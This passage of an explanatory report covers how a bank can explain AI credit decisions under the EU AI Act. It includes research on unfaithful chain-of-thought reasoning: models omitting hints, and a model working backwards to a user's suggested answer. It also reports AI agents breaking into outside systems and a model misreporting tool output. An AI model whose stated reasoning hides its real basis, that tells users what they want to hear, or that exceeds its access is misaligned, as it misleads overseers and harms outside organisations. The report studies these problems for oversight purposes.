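| Measures against bias in the training data | Yes | No |
| Proof of the model's identity, such as a file fingerprint | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | Yes |
| Evaluation results | Not on the form | Not on the form |
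| Ways to explain an output | Not on the form | Not on the form |

The bank can ask for more. Under the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page reproduces, a company that has signed must supply further information if a firm needs it to understand the model or to comply with the Act. It normally has 14 days to do so, but it may still protect its trade secrets. The bank's letter should therefore be specific: *Which identifier fixes the version we use, and how much notice do you give before you withdraw it? What error rates have you measured on scanned payslips in our four languages? Does the interface return the model's full reasoning or a summary?*

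The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026, so no model company can yet claim a presumption of conformity by following one.

### What stays out of reach

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a graded arrangement in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Article 78 of the Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, obliges the authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. The European Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and may request access that extends to source code. A national authority assessing the bank's system can request parts of the model company's documentation through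 the AI Office, so an inspector may know more about the language model than the bank does.

The bank can send documents to the model and study its output. It can't find out whether its test documents, or others from the same payroll software, were in the training data, so it can't rule out data leakage. It also can't find out why the company made its design choices, or check for itself that the model is still the one it tested last month. Companies differ in how much they disclose voluntarily, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure these differences.

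If a company releases an open model, with its parameters under a free licence, Article 53 exempts the company from documenting the model for authorities and for firms like the bank, unless the model poses systemic risk. The bank might then get less documentation, but it could keep using the same version, run any test it liked and examine the model's internal workings. For someone who has to explain outputs, this access may well be more useful than the missing documentation.

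### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

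According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office asked makers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of use, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after AI agents from both companies had broken into outside organisations' systems during the summer.

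The reported topics don't include the information that model companies owe to firms like the bank. Those firms can complain to the European Commission themselves through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July. A firm must identify itself, give its reasons and provide enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The bank should keep a dated copy of every question it sends to the model company, including unanswered ones.

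### The model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The bank could show this text to the loan officer as the explanation. Doing so takes almost no extra work, and the text reads well. It can also be evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model computes each token from all the text before it, so a subtotal it has written down can feed into the answer. But a lot of computation also happens inside the network between one token and the next, and the text may not reflect any of it. A justification written after the answer is even weaker evidence, because the answer can't have depended on it.

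How far to trust the passage also depends on what kind of model wrote it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that when an ordinary model writes out its steps because a user told it to, those steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. There is somewhat more reason to trust the steps written by reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in text before answering.

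In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a model's stated reasoning can be trusted. They gave two reasoning models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's own suggestion, a visual pattern that marked one option, and a note presenting the answer as the product of unauthorised access to a computer system. If a model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance, then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

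Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the note about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek. Passages that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, about 2,060 tokens against 1,440 for Claude, so an officer shouldn't read detail as a sign of candour. Further training on problems that reward careful reasoning raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

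Multiple-choice hints are a severe test, because a model can adopt a hinted answer without any working. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, more of the real computation should appear in the written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives this view some support, reporting that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than reading only its actions and outputs. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, also reports that models reveal more when they reason for longer. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result on length, which came from comparing passages from one model at its usual setting.

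The benefit may shrink as models improve, though. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A bank that moves to a newer, more accurate version may get a less informative explanation, so it needs to retest the reasoning whenever it changes version.

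The bank can adapt Anthropic's design to its own documents. It takes 500 applications that the model recommends approving and adds a line to each saying that a colleague leaned towards refusal. The recommendation changes to refusal in 60 of them. When the bank reruns the same 500 without the line, 5 change because outputs vary from run to run. The line therefore accounts for about 55 changes. If the model's reasoning mentions the line in 22 of these cases, the acknowledgement rate is about 40%.

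*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested whether the explanations models give vary with a person's demographics. Five models received 80 scenarios, 20 of them about credit, in pairs that differed only in a demographic detail such as the applicant's name. Every prompt stated the decision and asked only for a justification. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, and also in tone and in how firmly they stated their conclusions. Veldanda calls all eight measured differences statistically significant, but the test only checked whether the absolute differences were greater than zero, which is true of almost any two texts. A fair comparison would use two names from the same group as a baseline. The bank should run the test with that baseline before it shows generated text to anyone.

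For contrast, Veldanda's study also had each model justify the opposite decision about the same person, and nearly every request produced a text. A loan officer who reads a fluent case for refusal should bear in mind that the same software would have written a case for approval.

### Attribution to parts of the input

Instead of reading what the model writes about itself, the bank can remove part of an application and see whether the recommendation changes:

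effect of part i = P(refuse | all parts) − P(refuse | all parts except i)

If the interface doesn't return probabilities, the bank can estimate them by running each version of the application several times. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs with all the documents, in 4 of 20 without the bank statement, and in 15 of 20 without the employer's letter. The effect of the statement is 70 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 22, so the statement clearly mattered. The effect of the letter is 15 points, with a margin of about 23, so it could be due to chance. The bank would need many more runs for a single applicant to distinguish an effect that small from noise.

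If two payslips both show a low income, removing one part at a time makes each appear irrelevant, as it did with the missed payment and the court judgment. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead removes random combinations of sentences, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a short linear formula to the results. This is essentially LIME with sentences in place of applicant facts, so its results also depend on the settings. It can also miss the redundancy unless enough of the random combinations leave out both payslips. The bank can avoid the problem by treating all documents about income as one part.

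A heat map of a model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it, may not show why the model gave its answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different weights could often give the same prediction in the text classifiers of the time. A heat map is poor evidence of a reason if it could have looked quite different without changing the answer.

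Removal tests show which document affected the recommendation, and they can be run on a model accessed through a provider's interface. They do not show how the model interpreted the document. If the model mistook a monthly rent payment of €900 for a loan instalment, the test would correctly show that the bank statement was decisive, but the officer would still not know that the recommendation rested on a misreading.

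### Tracing the computation inside the model

To see what the model made of a document, someone has to look inside it. Because of superposition, single units rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers begin by separating the features, most often with a sparse autoencoder. From the unit values x at one point in the model, it computes a long list of feature strengths f, and from these a rebuilt version of x, written x̂:

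f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets its weight relative to errors in x̂. Each column of V is one feature's pattern of unit values. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the unit values. The variation that an autoencoder misses can affect the model's predictions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI passed GPT-4's unit values through an autoencoder with 16 million features in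 *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but to follow a calculation, researchers need to know how one state leads to the next. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder. It takes the values that enter a layer's main block of units and learns to reproduce the outputs of the blocks from that layer onwards, again through a few active features. Replacing all of these blocks with the transcoder gave the researchers a replacement model built from features they could label. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

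A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain the original, so the researchers patch it for each text they study. They copy the attention pattern from the original model, measure the transcoder's error at every point, and add that error back as a fixed amount. The patched replacement then gives exactly the original output for that text. This perfect match proves nothing about understanding, since the error terms stand in for whatever the features missed. What the patching does achieve is to make the remaining arithmetic simple. The input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier ones:

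input to feature t = Σ (strength of feature s × fixed weight from s to t) + errors + constant

An attribution graph shows features as points and these contributions as arrows, running from the words of the prompt to the next token. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the points and arrows that contribute least. They report that this removes about nine-tenths of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

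*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for a sum of around 92. Another path works out only the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". Neither path gives the answer alone, but if the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, say, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

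When the researchers asked the model to explain how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contains no carrying step. The model learned from human text how people explain addition, and it separately learned, in training, how to add. Because the answer is right and the explanation describes a correct way to do the sum, a reader who saw only the response would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

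The same paper describes a case closer to the bank's worries. The model had to work with the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute unaided. The user said they had got 4 as the final result. The graph showed the model working backwards from the 4 to choose an intermediate value that would produce it, while its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. A loan officer who types "looks like a refusal to me" before asking for an analysis might likewise get one worked backwards from the refusal.

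Graphs like these are hypotheses, and the researchers test them by changing features in the original model. When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is much stronger evidence for the graph than a plausible label.

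The researchers report that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even then, the graphs capture only a fraction of the model's computation. Reading one took a person a few hours for a prompt of some tens of words, while a loan application with three payslips and a bank statement runs to thousands. The original graphs also don't show why the model attends to some parts of the text and not others, which could be what an officer wants to know about a long document.

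Later work has begun to fill some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to attention. In 2026 the tools moved from demonstrations into safety checks before release. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using attribution graphs and related methods to investigate odd behaviour, such as the model misreporting what a software tool had returned. This is progress for the company that holds the parameters, but it relies on specialists investigating selected cases, and a bank would need a method that runs on every application.

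For now, the bank can't trace a rented model because the interface doesn't expose the unit values. It could trace an open model if it had the staff. Otherwise, it can ask the model company whether anyone has studied how the model processes financial documents, though the answer will probably be no.

### What the file can truthfully say

The technical file can report what the language model does, how often it is wrong on the bank's own documents, and which parts of an application change its output. It can't truthfully present the model's written reasoning as the reason for a recommendation. An entry might read: *The language model reads income, employer and debts from uploaded documents and gives the page and line for each. Its maker supplied no test results for this task, so we ran our own. On 2,000 payslips, it read monthly income correctly in 1,984 (99.2%; 95% interval 98.8–99.6%). We don't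 know how it arrives at a reading. We do not show its written reasoning to loan officers, because in our test the reasoning mentioned a planted remark in only about 40% of the cases that the remark had influenced.*

This entry describes a narrower system than the one the bank first had in mind, since the model no longer drafts a recommendation. The bank has reason to narrow it because an officer can check a figure against the applicant's documents, but not a recommendation to refuse. If the model reports a monthly income of €2,340 from page 2 of the payslip, the officer can look at that page. Software can also check the figure by confirming that pay minus deductions gives the net amount and that the same amount arrived in the applicant's account. The bank would learn whether a recommendation was right only after twelve months, and never for applicants it refused. To trust a recommendation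 when making the decision, the officer would need a faithful explanation of it, which neither the model's own account nor a removal test provides.

The narrower design also keeps the decision in the tree model, which the bank has better tools to explain. The trees compute a score from the figures in the table, and the bank can test the explanation of that score as it did before.

Narrowing the model's task does not remove every error. An officer can check a debt that the model found, but she would have to read the whole statement to notice one it missed. The bank therefore needs people to read a sample of files in full. If they read 600 files and find no missed debt, the bank can be 95% confident that the model misses debts in fewer than about 0.5% of files. Letters are harder because much of the useful information in them doesn't fit in a table, such as an illness that explains three missed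 payments. The model can copy the relevant passage word for word and leave the officer to judge it.

The bank may be giving up accuracy. A model that reads everything might pick up signs of trouble that the 40 inputs leave out, and so predict defaults better than the trees do. The bank can test this by having the model draft recommendations on past loans made after its training data ends, and comparing them with what happened, without showing them to anyone who makes lending decisions. If the gain is large, the bank has a trade-off to record under Annex IV between avoiding more defaults and being able to explain its refusals properly.

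## Deciding how well a person must understand, and testing it

The bank has tested its explanation against the model, but a loan officer may still misread the explanation. Nobody can call an explanation sufficient until someone sets a threshold of understanding, which is a stated level of comprehension that the explanation must produce. Neither the AI Act nor experts' definitions of explainability set one. The bank therefore has to choose its own threshold and test whether its officers reach it.

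### Who must understand, and what

Article 13, in the European Commission's text, requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output, with "an appropriate type and degree of transparency". But a deployer is usually an organisation, and the article doesn't specify who within it must be able to interpret the output. A bank's risk manager, for example, may easily interpret a score that baffles a new loan officer.

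Article 14 is more specific about what the person must understand. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the people who oversee it to "properly understand" its capacities and limitations and to "correctly interpret" its output. The word "correctly" gives testers something to check, because it implies that an interpretation can be wrong. However, the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The wording is weakest on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The system need only enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, and a person can be aware of it and still accept every recommendation.

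ISO/IEC define explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Whoever applies the definition chooses the audience. The reasons can be a rationale, which is the information on which the system based its decision, or a justification, which is sufficient grounds for the decision, whether or not they affected the system. A text that gives good grounds for refusing a loan could therefore count as an explanation even if the scoring system refused it on other grounds. ISO/IEC treat transparency as a separate property, the communication of appropriate information to the people concerned. They acknowledge that the field uses these terms inconsistently and that some experts use "interpretability" for what ISO/IEC call "explainability".

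Researchers haven't settled how well a person must understand a model either. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton's strictest sense, simulatability, requires that a person can finish the whole calculation in "reasonable" time, which Lipton concedes is subjective. Looser senses require only that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that experts understand the training procedure. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if someone can explain it "in understandable terms to a human". They don't specify which human, but they propose tests. In one, counterfactual simulation, a person has to say what must change for the model to give a different output.

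In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven standards, guidelines and laws from 2019 to 2024, including the AI Act. No two had fully compatible ideas of transparency. All seven tied their requirements to a target group, but often left it unclear who belonged to it.

### One explanation, five verdicts

Suppose the bank's screen shows a loan officer the following (all the bank's figures in this section are illustrative): *Estimated risk of default: 9%. Recommendation: refuse (cut-off 5.7%). Compared with applicants just below the cut-off: missed payment +0.40; income and debts +0.25; short time in job +0.10; everything else −0.12.*

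The contributions are SHAP values in log-odds. They correctly add up to 0.63, the difference in log-odds between the reference group's average risk of 5% and the applicant's 9%. The officer wonders whether the applicant would have passed without the missed payment. Subtracting its contribution of 0.40 gives a risk of 6.2%, which is still too high for approval. But when the bank reruns the scorer without the missed payment, the risk is 4.5% and the recommendation is to approve, because the missed payment interacts with her debts.

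| Reading | What the person must be able to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, read narrowly | Say that about 9 in 100 such applicants default and that the system recommends refusal | Pass |
| ISO/IEC, with the modelling team as audience | Name the facts that raised the risk, and by how much | Pass |
| ISO/IEC, with loan officers as audience | The same | Fail, if officers don't know what +0.40 means |
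| Lipton's strictest sense | Work through the calculation in reasonable time | Fail |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual test | Say whether she would pass without the missed payment | Fail |

A provider that chooses its reading after seeing these results can always report a pass.

### Whether the rules should fix a level

Supporters of open wording point out that people need explanations for different purposes. ISO/IEC contrast a developer, who can use details of the system's inner workings, with a loan applicant, who needs facts she can understand and control. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that people who oversee credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning, while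 those who oversee autonomous vehicles need to stay vigilant for long periods. One exam would probably not suit all these people.

A detailed rule would also become outdated quickly. Most of the documents that Genovesi and colleagues compared predate the wide use of large language models and have gaps as a result. Finally, a fixed test is easy to game. If every provider had to show that its users could answer the same twenty questions, training courses would soon teach those twenty answers. Langer and colleagues have a similar worry about checklists. An auditor could tick "the overseer has received adequate training" without learning whether the overseer catches errors.

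In the same paper, Langer and colleagues warn against open wording. Without concrete standards, they argue, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", because a provider can always claim afterwards that it chose the best available option. Small firms that can't afford a compliance department may respond to the uncertainty by not using AI at all. Genovesi and colleagues also see a substantial need for clearer, standardised requirements. In 2016, Lipton asked about an earlier EU law how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not "merely appeasing".

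The law is also harder to enforce because it doesn't say how well a person must understand a system. One national authority might accept a signed training record for a product while another demands an experiment with users. An authority that wanted to penalise a bank because its officers didn't understand their system would have to show what level of understanding they had failed to reach.

The critics are right up to a point. Differences in context and the risk of gaming are good reasons not to impose the same questions and pass mark on everyone, but a provider should still have to name its audience, task and pass mark before it tests. A standard could require this for every high-risk system and leave the values to the provider, much as it could for accuracy. Such a rule would fit into CEN-CENELEC's drafts on transparency and human oversight, and the human oversight draft has been on sale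 since September 2026. For the testing itself, Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear, which would spare small firms some expense.

### Four abilities to measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of testing. In the most convincing, real users do their real task. The second takes fewer resources and has lay people do a simplified task. The third takes the fewest because it involves no people and relies on a proxy, such as the number of rules in a model. A proxy is reasonable only if somebody has shown that it tracks human understanding. A provider that writes "the explanation names only five inputs, so it is easy to understand" is relying on a proxy that may never have been tested in this way.

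Tests with people can measure four abilities:

- **Predicting the output.** The person sees a case and the explanation and says what the model will do.
- **Predicting the effect of a change.** The person says whether a different income, for instance, would reverse the recommendation.
- **Spotting errors.** The person finds the cases in which the model has gone wrong.
- **Appropriate reliance.** The person follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

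The pass mark for yes/no questions has to allow for guessing. Someone who guesses on ten questions has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. With twenty questions and a pass mark of sixteen, the chance falls to 0.6%.

Appropriate reliance needs two figures, because a single one can hide blind trust. If the model is right in a share q of cases, and the person follows right advice at rate a and overrides wrong advice at rate b, then

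joint accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

The bank's scorer is right about 89% of applicants. An officer who accepts every recommendation is right 89% of the time but catches no errors. A second officer overrides 40% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. Her joint accuracy with the scorer is 0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.40, which is also about 89%. With a model this accurate, overriding 1% of the right recommendations cancels out the gain from overriding about 8% of the wrong ones. Joint accuracy alone therefore wouldn't show whether an officer checks the recommendations.

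### The apartment experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model also notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model had two inputs for some people and eight for others. Some people also saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The two-input formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

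In the first experiment, each person practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of twelve more, the person guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model badly overpriced it because the formula added the full amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

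People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output. Yet they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model, although following them would have improved their estimates. On the odd apartment, people who saw a formula corrected the model less than people who did not. The later experiments changed one thing at a time:

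| Experiment | People | What was different | Correcting the model on the odd apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with a visible formula |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse with a visible formula |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse with a visible formula; no difference with the warning |

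Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people, who studied the coefficients and missed the three bathrooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since a one-line warning removed the gap. The first two experiments also support it, since the visible eight-input formula contained the most information and led to the worst results on ordinary apartments. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it.

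The participants were lay people who earned at most $2.50, and they used only one type of model. Trained loan officers might do better. Even so, the results cast doubt on the idea that a readable model is enough to ensure human oversight. The bank's additive model would be easier for its developers to check, and the researchers found the odd apartments when they read the formula and saw that it overvalued bathrooms. But showing a loan officer 40 curves could make her less likely to notice that something is wrong with the file she is reviewing.

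### Do explanations improve decisions?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 74 studies in which people made decisions with help from AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most gave participants no chance to learn. The typical study gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right.

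Berger and colleagues measured results in Hedges' g, which is the difference in performance between the team and its better member, divided by the standard deviation. Where people had explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). Where they had both, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). The second estimate rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may account for the difference. The negative figure compares the team with its better member, not with a team that had no explanations, so it doesn't prove that explanations did harm.

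Still, feedback plausibly teaches people when to trust an explanation. This matters to the bank because its officers get feedback late on the loans they approve and never on the ones they refuse. The bank can supply the missing feedback by training officers on old loans with known outcomes.

An explanation also has to contain something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments from this angle. Explanations reliably helped people spot fake hotel reviews, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations added little to what readers could already see. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, lay people were more likely to reach the experts' answer when the AI gave an explanation. This is consistent with the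 need for new information, since lay people have much to learn about radiology.

The form of the explanation can also matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which showing people similar past cases improved their decisions, but highlighting the important inputs did not. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on each input's influence. A provider might reasonably have expected the opposite, because counterfactuals directly state what would have changed the decision.

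Fluent text carries its own risk. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, but lower among those who read a persuasive one. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a further reason for the bank not to let a language model argue for refusal. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of 20 studies of explainability, found that some explanations raised trust and reliance, while others increased mental effort, slowed people down or left trust unchanged. Higher trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because the AI may not be reliable enough to justify it.

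### The feeling of understanding

The easiest test is to ask officers to rate how well they understand the screen. But almost any explanation raises their ratings, and a higher rating does not show that they can do anything better than before. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with an AI that recommended settings for an egg-cooking machine. On a scale where 3 was neutral and 4 meant "agree", their average agreement that they understood the recommendations was 3.38 without an explanation and 3.92 with one. Which of three formats they saw made no significant difference. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explained a model's behaviour. Adding an AI-written commentary raised both their sense of understanding and their trust.

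The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people believe they know how a zip or a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports a similar finding about AI by Chromik and colleagues. After reading explanations of a system, users felt that they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

The feeling can turn into over-reliance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without judging its content. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to incorrect recommendations. The paper recommends interfaces that force users to check a recommendation before they can accept it, for example by asking "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" An officer with forty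 files to clear would probably soon start giving token answers, so the bank should test this remedy too.

Self-ratings are worth collecting alongside a real test so that the two can be compared. An officer who is 90% sure of her answers but right only 60% of the time is a greater risk than one who is equally accurate and knows how often she is wrong.

### A worked threshold for loan officers

The bank wants its explanation to help officers notice when a recommendation rests on a mistake. It tests this with old applications in which it has planted a fault that the documents reveal, such as a debt that appears twice or a missed payment that a letter shows was the bank's own error. It can't test this by checking which borrowers later defaulted, because if an applicant with a 9% risk goes on to repay, the refusal wasn't necessarily a mistake, and no officer could have foreseen the outcome from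 the file.

| Element | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
| Audience | Loan officers with at least six months in the job, chosen at random; nobody who helped to build the scorer |
| Training | The standard course, then 30 practice files with answers |
| Task | Accept or set aside each recommendation, with a reason, within ten minutes |
| Cases | 40 applications, 12 of them with a fault that reverses the recommendation |
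| Comparison group | Same training, files, scores and recommendations, but no explanation |
| Pass mark for faults | Officers with the explanation catch at least 55%, with the whole 95% interval above that level |
| Pass mark for benefit | They catch more faults than the comparison group, with the whole interval for the difference above zero |
| Pass mark for sound advice | They set aside no more than 10% of the 28 sound recommendations |
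| Pass mark for changes | They correctly answer at least 80% of 20 yes/no questions about whether a change would reverse a recommendation |

The 55% comes from a decision about how much harm to accept. The bank's audits find a fault that reverses the recommendation in about 2% of applications, or 200 of the 10,000 it handles each year. Management decides that officers may miss at most 90 of these, so they must catch at least 110, which is 55%. Someone else might set the limit at 50, so the file should name the person who chose 90 and give the reason. The test also limits how often officers may set aside sound advice, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all the faults without understanding any of them.

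The number of officers depends on how small a benefit the bank wants to be able to detect. For a difference of d between the groups, the usual approximation is

officers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

where SD is the standard deviation of the officers' scores. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With an SD of 20 percentage points and a d of 15, the bank needs 28 officers per group. About half the variance comes from testing each officer on only 12 faults, so doubling the faults to 24 would reduce the number to 21. The bank must count officers here, not decisions. Twenty-eight officers make 336 decisions about faulty files, but one careless officer's twelve misses are not twelve independent pieces of evidence.

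The test takes about a day and a half per officer, or 84 working days in total. A large lender can spare the time. A bank with only 30 officers would have 15 in each group and could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more, so it would learn little from a result of "no significant difference". It could instead have each officer judge half the files with the explanation and half without, though what officers learn in one half could affect their judgments in the other. A software house that sells scorers could recruit officers from several of its customers.

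A language model would be a much cheaper test subject than the officers, but it is a poor substitute. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied people trying to tell AI-generated texts from human ones. With the same basic explanations, a language model standing in for the participants was right 76.4% of the time, while real people did little better than chance. Explanations trained on real people's decisions raised human accuracy to 63.8%. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* had a related problem when it used AI models as test subjects. On one task, the models were so accurate without explanations that adding them could improve little.

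The bank's entry could read: *We set the pass marks before the test. Of 56 loan officers, 28 saw the explanation. They caught 68% of the faults (95% interval 60–76%), compared with 52% in the other group, a difference of 16 points (5–27). They set aside 9% of the sound recommendations. They answered only 66% of the questions about changes correctly, which is below our mark. The screen now tells officers to rerun the scorer instead of estimating the effect of a change themselves.*

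Because officers were randomly assigned to see the explanation, the bank can conclude that it helped them catch more faults, but not that it is faithful. An officer might find a duplicated debt because the explanation mentioned debts, even if debts had barely affected the score. Passing the test also doesn't prove compliance with Article 14, since no authority has said that 55% is enough, but it gives an inspector a specific claim to dispute.

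An average can also hide officers who catch almost nothing. The bank could offer more training to anyone who finds four or fewer of the twelve faults, but it shouldn't treat a single low score as proof of incompetence, because an officer who catches 60% of faults in the long run will still score that low about 6% of the time.

Faults are harder to catch in the officers' ordinary work than in the test, because only 2 in 100 files are faulty and attention drifts. In the test, nearly a third of the files contained a fault, and the officers knew that someone was watching. The bank can measure how many faults officers catch in ordinary work by telling them that it will occasionally add a faulty old file to the queue, and then adding one per officer each month. With 56 officers, that is 672 files a year. If the officers catch fewer than 55% of them, the bank should report this to the authorities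 in the file and have a second person check refusals until the rate recovers.

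## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The bank's loan officers have training, software and the applicant's file to help them understand a score, but the applicant has only a letter. The scorer gave one applicant a 9% risk of default, above the cut-off of 5.7% (the bank's figures are still illustrative), and the loan officer followed the recommendation and refused her the loan. The explanation she can demand depends on three EU laws and on how much of the decision the officer really made.

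### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Those elements cover more than the score. If the officer refused her because a payslip looked forged, that reason is a main element even though the model had no information about it.

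The organisation that deploys a model is responsible for explaining its decisions to the people they affect. A bank that bought its credit-scoring model from a software company must still answer the applicant itself, so it needs instructions for use that enable it to explain the decision.

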